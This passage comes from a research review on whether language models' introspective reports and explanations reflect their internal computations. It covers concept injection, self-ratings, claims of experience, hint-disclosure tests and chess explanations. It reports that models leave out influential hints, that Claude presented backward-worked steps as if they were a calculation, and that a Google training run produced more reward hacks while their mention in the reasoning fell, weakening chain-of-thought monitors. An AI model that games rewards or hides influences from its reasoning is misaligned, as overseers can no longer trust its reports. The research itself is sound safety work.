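Detecting an injection and naming its content could be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported 53.9 percent of injections but named the right concept for only 13.9 percent. For Llama, the figures were 31.7 and 12.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

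The wrong guesses suggest that the models often detected nothing about the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses were more concrete on average than the injected concepts. A model that could partly detect the concept should make related mistakes, such as "ocean" for "river", but these models seemed to default to common, concrete nouns.

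Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change one ability without changing the other as much:

- When they put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, naming improved more than detection. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 and 11.4 percentage points.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, detection stayed about the same, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often at the later layers.
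- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Its correct answers appeared after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and arrive at the injected concept's name separately. Continued steering makes the model likely to mention the concept, so a correct name may come from the steering rather than from recognizing the injected thought. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice a change in themselves and then invent a plausible explanation.

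A model that reports an injection may not have detected it. The injection can make the model more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question, and trials without an injection can't reveal this. Lederman and Mahowald therefore asked Qwen other questions during injections. At one setting, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Its detection rate exceeded the rates of all these false claims only at certain layers.

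Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examined what the models were detecting when they reported an injected thought. They added trials in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from changed activations.

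This suggests that the models were responding to a general sign of abnormality. Singh and colleagues describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a norm exceeds a threshold. It would detect many injections without representing anything about its own state. The message would still be informative, as a warning light is, but its wording would suggest far more self-knowledge than the program had.

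A model can also appear to introspect when it is using only the text. Ji-An and colleagues gave models examples from which they learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Singh and colleagues later found that a simple classifier predicted these labels about as well using only the initial word vectors. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing.

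### Ratings on a scale

Researchers sometimes ask models to rate a state with a number, which avoids the problem of interpreting words like "shimmer". Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested such ratings in eight open models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Each model took part in 100 conversations of ten turns. After each turn, the researchers asked questions such as how happy the model was from 0 to 9, then removed the question before continuing. They calculated the rating from the probabilities of the ten digits:

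rating = Σ d × p(d)

If the model gives 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, its rating is 7.

The researchers trained probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They built each probe by comparing a model's activations under opposite instructions, such as to act happy or to act sad. The labels refer to directions in the activations and do not imply that the models have feelings. Steering along these directions changed the models' writing as expected, as judged by a separate model.

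Over a conversation, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell. Within turns, the ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Martorell and Bianchi found a significant positive relationship in 13 of the 32 model-state combinations, and even there the probe scores accounted for only 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings.

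The relationship was much stronger for the state measured after the question, just before the model answered. It was then significant in 19 combinations and explained 13.6 percent of the variation. The question had typically changed the probe score by 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response changed it by the same amount, so the emotional subject was not the cause. A rating may therefore partly describe the model's state while it answers, but reveal little about its state during the conversation.

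To test for a causal link, Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along each probe's direction while keeping the conversation the same. The rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points between opposite settings. As a control, they steered the two smallest Llama models along 20 random directions. The probe's direction had a larger effect than any of the random ones in 4 of 8 cases.

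The models' internal states therefore influence their ratings, but the ratings don't closely match the particular state the question asks about. A rating was more strongly related to the probe for the same state than to the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and about 8 would be expected by chance. A finer comparison did find a slightly stronger relationship with the matching probe. The ratings also changed little when the researchers asked about the user's state instead of the model's. A model that rates its interest at 8 may be responding to something general about the conversation.

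An earlier version of the study had much more positive results, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between ratings and the state before the question in Llama 3.2 3B, and even higher ones for two of the states in Llama 3.1 8B. The later version used more conversations and models and built its probes differently. Such a large change is a reason to be cautious about results from a single set of probes.

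### Claims of experience

A model's claim to have experiences can't settle whether it has them, but such claims offer another way to test what changes the words models use for their internal states. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models to focus on focus itself and to keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked them what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was.

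Six of the models described an experience in 66 to 100 percent of trials after the self-referential prompt, but in at most 2 percent after control prompts, such as one about Roman history. The exception, Claude Opus 4, described one in every trial after the self-referential prompt and also when it received only the final question.

Berg and colleagues then steered Llama 3.3 70B using sparse autoencoder features labelled as deception and role-play. After the self-referential prompt, they asked whether the model was conscious and told it to answer honestly. The answer was yes in 96 percent of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16 percent when they amplified them. If the claims of consciousness were only role-play, amplifying the features should have made those claims more common. Berg and colleagues suggest that the models may instead be role-playing when they deny having experiences.

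As further evidence, Berg and colleagues note that Llama also answered general factual questions more truthfully with the features suppressed than with them amplified (0.44 against 0.20). But this comparison doesn't show whether suppression made the model more honest or amplification made it less accurate. The labels on the features are also interpretations. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as role-play, in which case suppressing these features would not remove it.

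Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, checked the denials by training classifiers on questions with known answers. The classifiers used a model's activations to detect whether it treats "yes" as the true answer. Some training prompts forced the model to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth, so that the classifiers would learn to distinguish the model's output from what it represents as true. Kaiser and Enderby tested open models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters.

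The models usually denied being sentient, and the most reliable classifier agreed with the denials. But it disagreed when a model denied knowing about subjects such as fraud, which the model probably did know about. This makes it less likely that the classifier was only predicting the model's next word. The other two kinds of classifier were less reliable and often matched whatever answer the prompt had forced.

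Kaiser and Enderby also tried a self-referential prompt similar to the one Berg and colleagues used. The table gives the average probabilities of answering "yes" to questions about being sentient or having experiences.

| Question and measure | Usual prompt | Self-referential prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B about itself, answer | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 32B about itself, classifier | 0.11 | 0.05 |
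| Qwen3 32B about humans, answer | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B about itself, answer | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B about itself, classifier | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B about humans, answer | 0.96 | 0.62 |

The prompt made Qwen and Llama more likely to claim experiences, but the classifier's score for whether they represented these claims as true hardly rose. In GPT-OSS 20B, both measures rose somewhat. Qwen and Llama also answered less confidently that humans have experiences, so the effect may be partly due to an odd prompt making their answers less decisive. The classifier's score for the claim about humans fell too, which suggests that the classifier is less reliable under this prompt.

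The measurements in both studies can be correct. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that suppressing the deception features may change what a model represents as true about itself, rather than reveal what it already represented. Researchers could test this by applying the classifier while suppressing the features.

### Partial correspondence or confabulation

Some self-reports contain information that an outsider would lack, as Nisbett and Wilson's criterion requires. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, which it did better than a second model with the same information about that behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the factors in a decision. The models could then state the weights accurately, although they may have been recalling stored knowledge instead of observing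 the decision as they made it.

More recent injection experiments also support a partial correspondence between models' reports and their internal states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's activations at different positions without changing the visible text, and found evidence that the alterations caused the changes in the model's reports. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites work in which the effect persisted even though the researchers removed the injected vector before asking for a report. The reports can therefore draw on earlier activations.

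However, models often fail Nisbett and Wilson's test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Song and colleagues that compared models' judgments about sentences, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed overall.

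These findings conflict less if different parts of a self-report have different sources. When Qwen wrote that it detected a thought about an apple, the claim of detection often depended on the injection, but the word "apple" usually did not. The more specific a self-report is, the more likely it is to include something the model made up. Experiments give some support to treating "something is unusual" as a report of an internal state, at least when the disturbance is large, but very little to treating a detailed account of a shimmering loop of self-reference the same way.

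The injected vectors were also chosen to be strong enough to notice, and ordinary conversations may not produce anything comparable. Even these large disturbances can go unreported. Lederman and Mahowald found that in trials where Qwen and Llama denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as in trials without an injection. Later layers then reversed this preference, so the models' answers left out information present in their activations.

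*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested whether a model would report an injected "pain" state, meaning a direction in its activations. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, no method of asking produced more reports of pain than the controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A model's failure to mention a state is therefore weak evidence that the state is absent.

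## Explanations of how an answer was reached

A user who asks a model how it got an answer is asking what caused the answer, and Nisbett and Wilson found that people are bad at reporting causes of this kind. Addition is a good test case because researchers have traced how one model adds two numbers and can compare those steps with the model's own account.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It correctly answered 95. They traced this answer with the method they had used for the capital of Texas, and found two groups of features working in parallel:

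1. One group estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other group finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorized addition table, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. Both results make "95" more likely. Among numbers ending in 5, 95 is 3 away from 92, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away.

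The estimate only needs to be less than 5 off, because the nearest number with the right last digit is then the correct sum.

The addition-table feature was also active when Claude completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, so Claude predicted 1995. To test the feature, the researchers replaced it with one for 9 plus 9, and the prediction changed to 1998.

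When asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the traced circuits contained no carrying step. Claude's explanation is clear, well ordered and free of hedges because the textbook method is easy to describe that way. A reader who took these features as signs that the model had used a carrying procedure would be wrong.

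Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through a separate process, and training did not require its explanation to match its method.

The tracing method captures only part of Claude's computation. The result also comes from a case where Claude answered immediately. If Claude had written out the column method first, the carried 1 could have helped produce the answer.

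Steps that a model writes before its answer can mislead too. In another problem, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude can't calculate this cosine directly. Its features combined the user's 4 with the coming multiplication by 5 to produce 0.8, which Claude wrote as the cosine. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4, so the written steps didn't show that it had worked backward from the user's answer.

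When the researchers suggested a different answer, Claude's written steps led to that answer. But when the problem contained the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it reached the correct result whatever answer they suggested.

### Hints that models don't mention

Changing a suggested answer requires no access to activations, so researchers can run a similar test on many models. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert chose B. If the model switches to B when the hint is present, they count the answer as influenced. They then check whether the model's text mentions the hint:

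disclosure rate = (influenced answers with a mention of the hint) / (all influenced answers)

*Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often hints made 12 reasoning models switch their answers. Averaged over six kinds of hint, the rate ranged from 20.2 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6 percent for Qwen3.5 27B.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords referring to a hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced an open reasoning model's answer, checking both the reasoning and the final answer.

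| Where the hint appears | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88 percent of cases, while the final answer mentioned it in about 33 percent. When the reasoning mentioned the hint, the final answer also mentioned it 37 percent of the time. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore miss the hint's influence in about two thirds of cases.

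The 88 percent figure may overstate how candid the reasoning is. A keyword search would count "the hint says B, but I'll work it out myself" as an acknowledgment, although the model is denying that the hint influenced it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) includes "notice", "observe" and "note that" in its list of acknowledgments, so a remark such as "note that the reaction gives off heat" would count as disclosing a hint.

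Chance can also distort the results. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations each time it receives the same input. Suppose a model picks A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. If a researcher runs the same question twice, there is a 21 percent chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the model will answer A and then B, even without a hint. The same switch can happen when a hint is present but has no effect, and the explanation would then have no reason to mention it. Researchers need repeated runs to separate a hint's influence from random switching.

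A model's explanation of its answer can leave out an influence even when that influence is written in its chain of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning. The insertions reliably changed the models' outputs, but when the researchers asked about the change, the models rarely mentioned the insertions. Qwen3 235B acknowledged extreme insertions in only 17.9 percent of cases, though it acknowledged plausible ones more often.

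### Explanations that predict behaviour

Hint tests check explanations for particular omissions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much useful information an explanation contains. They proposed that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will respond to similar inputs.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, sees this decision and the description of another patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. The predictor guesses what the first model will decide about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

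gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The average gain was 42.8 percent for questions about diabetes but only 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas.

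Randomness explains less than half of the shortfall. A predictor that always predicted Qwen3 32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for predictors given its explanations.

Some explanations were misleading. For about 6 to 15 percent of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. It chose the option that killed the men both times, so the stated principle can't account for both decisions.

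The broader results don't clearly show that models hide social bias, though such cases might suggest it. When models predicted people's income, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation changed, but not if sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the details that matter most to the task.

They also applied a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer, and measured the gain again.

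| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every model family, so they pass the test. But explanations written by other models provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Any capable model that is given the question and the answer can therefore provide most of what a predictor learns from an explanation.

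Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. A model could have such knowledge without observing how it reached a particular decision, because the same weights produce both the decision and the explanation. If the model has learned to treat chest pain as more important than cholesterol, that tendency can shape both, which would make the explanation accurate.

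### Prediction and mechanism are different standards

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 fails this standard because the traced circuits don't carry a 1. But the account would do very well by Mayne and colleagues' standard, because someone who believed it could use the column method to predict Claude's answer to any other sum that Claude adds correctly.

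The two methods give different answers only when they go wrong. If the correct sum is 95, a person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. Forgetting can't produce 105, but an estimate of size that is too high could. A test that included only sums Claude gets right would therefore not reveal the difference. Conversely, a complete list of the active features could describe the mechanism correctly and still be too complicated to help anyone predict the next answer.

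The relevant standard depends on the purpose. A doctor who wants to know whether a model would change its diagnosis for an older patient needs a good prediction. A developer who wants to know how the model will behave on inputs unlike any in the tests has more reason to care about the mechanism, because two mechanisms that agree on familiar inputs can differ on new ones.

The hint tests and the prediction tests also cover different situations. Hint tests count only cases in which a suspicious influence changed the answer, and many hints give the model a reason not to mention them. Mayne and colleagues averaged over ordinary details that a model has no obvious reason to hide. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness when a model might try to conceal its reasoning.

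Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint tests will become less useful because stronger models follow hints less often. If a model never follows hints, researchers have no influenced answers to check for disclosure. The rates in *Lie to Me* suggest that many open models still follow hints often enough for the tests to work.

### Explaining chess moves

Researchers can also check explanations using chess, because a program can list every legal move and judge how good each one is. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the move it explains. GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed the moves from the explanations, then asked a second model, the decoder, to work out which move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen.

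The table shows how often two decoders named the right move first, in a smaller test on 50 puzzles.

| What the decoder saw | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and explanation without move notation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and explanation without any direct clues to the move | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Board and explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

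The full explanations made the move easy to find, but mainly because they named it. Without the move's name, the explanations helped the decoders only slightly more than the board alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. However, the decoders were poor at chess, so they may have missed information that a good player would have used.

GPT-4.1-mini did much better with its own explanations on the full set of puzzles, recovering its move 38 to 40 percent of the time after Parfenova had removed the move notation. This could mean that its explanations contain information that other models can't use, or that GPT-4.1-mini chose the same move again when given the same board. The board-only control would distinguish between these possibilities, but it covered only Llama and Qwen.

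In chess puzzles involving rook endings, GPT-4.1-mini's explanations were easier to match to the chosen move when they used the expected vocabulary, such as "checking" or "rook activity" (52 percent, against 40 percent without it). But the moves they explained were correct slightly less often (9 against 14 percent). The model found the correct move in only about 8 percent of all puzzles, and about half of its moves were illegal or unreadable. These results may not apply to a model that plays well and has a real line of calculation to describe.

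Reading an explanation can also affect a model's preferences, even when the explanation is irrelevant. Parfenova had Qwen2.5 32B rank every legal move in 50 puzzles. The model placed the correct move in its top three 42 percent of the time from the board alone, but only 26 percent of the time after reading a short explanation from a different puzzle. Longer irrelevant explanations that imitated calculation reduced the figure from 40 to 22 percent.

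### Why human and model explanations differ in style

Parfenova also compared the wording of the models' explanations with transcripts of people talking through chess positions. Of 113 linguistic features, 102 differed significantly between the two. In passages of 50 words, people used an average of 4.3 hedges and the models used 1.5. The models' sentences were more than twice as long, with more nouns and fewer pronouns.

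The human texts were automatic transcripts of speech, while the models' texts were written, so differences in their wording don't establish that people search and doubt while models proceed directly to an answer. People speaking about a board they can see say "here" and "this one" where a writer has to name a square. Speech also tends to have shorter sentences than writing, whatever the subject.

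The timing also differed, because some of the speakers were thinking aloud before they had settled on a move, while the models were explaining a move they had already chosen. Ericsson and Simon distinguished these two kinds of report in people. The distinction matters because a grandmaster who wrote up the same position for a magazine would probably hedge less than one still looking for the move.

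The number of significant features also overstates the strength of the evidence, because the 336 human passages came from only five sources. One speaker's habits could appear in dozens of passages that the statistical test treated as independent. Parfenova calls the comparison exploratory for these reasons. Differences in process may have contributed to the differences in wording, but a fairer comparison would have people and models produce the same kind of text about the same positions.

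### Training models to explain their computations

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, training them on correct descriptions of their own computations might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with three kinds of question about a target model:

- What does a direction in the activations represent? If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
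- How would the output change if someone replaced part of the activations? For "Paris is the capital of", activations copied from "Rome is the capital of" might change the answer from France to Italy.
- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change if someone removed a hint from it?

The researchers found the correct answers by experiment, for example by removing the hint and running the target again. They then trained an explainer, either a copy of the target or a different model, to give these answers, and tested it on new cases. The table shows how often explainers gave an exact description of the outcome when the target was Qwen3 8B.

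| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the answer changed about half the time. Li and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that models can leave a decisive hint out of their chain of thought. Training greatly reduced the problem, at least for short hints of a single form.

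The results for the first question make it less likely that Qwen's advantage over Llama simply means Qwen is a better explainer. The target there was Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama's descriptions matched the reference descriptions better than Qwen's did (76.2 against 70.3 on a scale from 0 to 100). Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internal workings.

For the questions about activations, some of this access may come from the input format. The researchers inserted the activation vector into the explainer's input as if it were a word. A copy of the target can already use such a vector, but a different model first has to learn to translate it. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, did about as well as the target's copy. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse, but when the researchers first trained the translation separately, its score on ordinary activations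 rose from 12.6 to 33.8, compared with 49.7 for the target's copy.

The hint question avoids this problem because the explainer receives only text. But a copy of Qwen could work out a hint's effect by answering the question without the hint, much as the target would. This would be a useful kind of self-prediction but would not require the model to observe how the hint had affected its answer. The target also stayed fixed while training changed the explainer, so the trained copy was describing an earlier version of itself.

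### When training changes the wording

Training can also make a model's text less informative about what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacking (getting a high score from the grader without properly doing the task), from a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

The passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) describes this as a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while characteristics of hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

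A reader who counted words about hacking would have thought that the model was improving when it was getting worse. A rough calculation shows what happened to the hacks themselves. Suppose that there were 100 at the start, and that their number grew by the same 26 percent as their characteristics did:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
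| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the number of hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by about a tenth, far less than the 61 percent fall in vocabulary. The model may have still mentioned many of its hacks but used fewer words about them. The number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

The change also made the lack of any mention of hacking weaker evidence that a solution was honest. If honest solutions never mention hacking, then at the start they were about 9 times as likely as hacks to have reasoning that didn't mention it (1 / 0.112). At the end, they were less than 3 times as likely (1 / 0.364). A monitor that still used the original ratio would have been overconfident that such solutions were honest, and no one could have detected this from an individual text.

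Reasoning might become less explicit during training even without direct pressure on it, for example because the model learns to solve tasks in fewer words. Google therefore compared the run with a similar one from after it had stopped exposing the reasoning to this pressure. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the later run, which supports Google's conclusion that the pressure caused the decline, though the comparison involves only two runs.

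Other training can push in the opposite direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The measure is mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains given the chain of thought C. The method doesn't need a monitor to score the reasoning, so the model isn't trained to get high scores from one.

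Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training to shorten the reasoning and in another because of training against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three cases, and the reasoning became more consistent with the output. But the reward is for predicting the output, so the method has the same limitation as Mayne and colleagues' measure. A chain of thought that gave the answer in its first sentence would make the output easy to predict, even if it contained nothing true about how the model had reached that answer.

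## How to validate a link between text and process

During Google's training run, a text that didn't mention hacking became weaker evidence of honesty. A claim that wording is linked to processing therefore applies to a particular model at a particular stage of training.

For the claim that a model hedges when it is unsure of its answer, the text feature is the number of hedges and the internal variable is a probe's confidence in the answer. The same procedure would work for topic shifts, abstract words or introspective vocabulary.

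### A procedure in eight steps

1. Choose the word list, the probe and the statistical test before looking at the results. A researcher who tries 20 word lists against 50 internal variables makes 1,000 comparisons, and about 50 will pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience study in which uncorrected tests of this kind found apparent brain activity in a dead fish.
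2. Measure hedges and confidence at the same points within a run. Totals for whole runs can correlate even if the two never change together, which is one weakness of the "loop" correlation. The confidence reading should come from just before the model writes the hedge. From the next token on, the hedge is part of the input, and the probe may simply be detecting the word.
3. Control for length, prompt, subject and position. Longer responses have more room for hedges, some prompts ask for caution, and medical questions may attract more hedges than arithmetic. A model may also hedge more near the start of a response, when it has worked out the least.
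4. Check that hedges are rare when the model is confident. A study of uncertain responses alone can't provide a likelihood ratio.
5. Change the model's confidence and see whether its hedging changes. A correlation could come from a third factor, such as the difficulty of the question, that affects both.
6. Change the hedges and see whether the model's confidence changes. A hedge may lower later confidence instead of reflecting earlier doubt.
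7. Repeat the test with new prompts, other models and other stages of training. The hedging habits of one model can be very different from those of another.
8. Report a likelihood ratio or an AUROC as well as a p-value. With 2,000 responses, a correlation of 0.05 is statistically significant, but it tells a reader almost nothing about any one response.

### Controlling for length

In an invented example of 100 responses, the number of hedges correlates with the model's internal uncertainty at 0.45. Response length correlates with the number of hedges at 0.70 and with uncertainty at 0.60. If length were the only connection between hedges and uncertainty, they would still correlate at about 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42.

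A partial correlation estimates what remains after removing the part that length can explain:

r(hedges, uncertainty | length) = (0.45 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √[(1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.60²)] = 0.03 / 0.571 ≈ 0.05

Before adjusting for length, hedges seemed to account for 20 percent of the variation in uncertainty (0.45²). After the adjustment, they account for about 0.3 percent of the variation that length does not explain. With only 100 responses, the 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted correlation runs from about −0.15 to 0.25, so a modest link is still possible.

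Controlling for response length can also remove a real link between uncertainty and hedging. Suppose that uncertainty leads the model to consider more options, which makes the response longer and adds hedges. Length is then part of how uncertainty produces hedges, so controlling for it hides the effect. The same three correlations between uncertainty, length and hedging could appear if length were only a confounder. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher would have to change the length directly, for example by making the model stop after a fixed number of tokens.

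The formula also assumes that the relationships are straight lines. Comparing responses of similar length avoids this assumption. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, did this for an internal variable that they call StALT. It measures how far the activations move from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change the token's vector most:

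StALT = [1 / (T − 1)] Σₜ Σₗ W(t, l) ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

Here h(t, l) is the activation vector at token t and layer l, W(t, l) is the weight of that layer, and T is the number of tokens. Furuya and Tanimura noticed the pattern in one small reasoning model and then tested the measure on others. StALT was usually higher when a reasoning model's answer was correct, especially in mathematics. But correct responses also tend to be shorter, and the number of tokens alone predicted correctness about as well. Among Qwen3 4B responses of similar length, StALT still predicted which ones were correct, so it wasn't only measuring length.

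The simplest way to control for prompt and subject is to sample several responses to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied a probe to the activations over the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies. Across different questions, the activations did not outperform every text-based method. But they still contained information about which of two answers to the same question was correct, which the question's difficulty can't explain.

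### A baseline from another model

The circularity objection still applies after these controls, because a model computes its activations from the text, which guarantees some agreement between the two. Researchers can use a second model to estimate how much. They record the internal variable in the model that writes the text, then have a different model read the same prompt and text and measure the same variable there. They then test whether the text feature predicts the writer's variable better than the reader's.

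In another invented example, the number of hedges in a text correlates at 0.40 with the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. If the number also correlates at 0.38 with the uncertainty of another model that only reads the text, almost any model that processed it would show the same link, so the hedges reveal little about the writer in particular. If the second correlation is only 0.10, the hedges probably reveal something about the writer beyond the effect of processing the text.

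A copy of the writer can't serve as the reader, because reading the text would give it the same activations. The two probes must also be equally good, since a noisy probe would lower the reader's correlation even if the reader's uncertainty matched the hedges as closely as the writer's does. Researchers can check this by swapping the roles. If the first model's uncertainty still correlates more strongly with the hedges when the second model writes the text, the first model probably has the better probe. The two correlations come from the same texts, so the test for independent correlations doesn't apply. Researchers should instead resample the texts to estimate how much the difference could vary by chance.

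*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment, which tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own future errors that another model's activations lack. The researchers gave the same questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. Some probes used the target's own activations, and others used another model's.

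On the full sets of questions, the target's own activations gave little or no advantage over the other model's. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems, so a probe that detected when one model would fail could predict the other's failures too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, the target's own activations had no advantage in mathematics and a small one on factual questions, where they closed about 5 percent of the gap between the score from the other model's activations and a perfect score.

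These probes read questions and predicted correctness, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model's wording reflects its state. But agreement between models would also affect a test of hedges. The writer and the reader may both be unsure about the same hard question, and the writer's hedges would then correlate with the uncertainty of both, even if they reflected the writer's own doubt. The most informative texts are those on which the writer is unsure and the reader is confident, or the reverse. If every text in the sample is of this kind, a feature with an AUROC of 0.60 for the writer's uncertainty must have an AUROC of 0.40 for the reader's.

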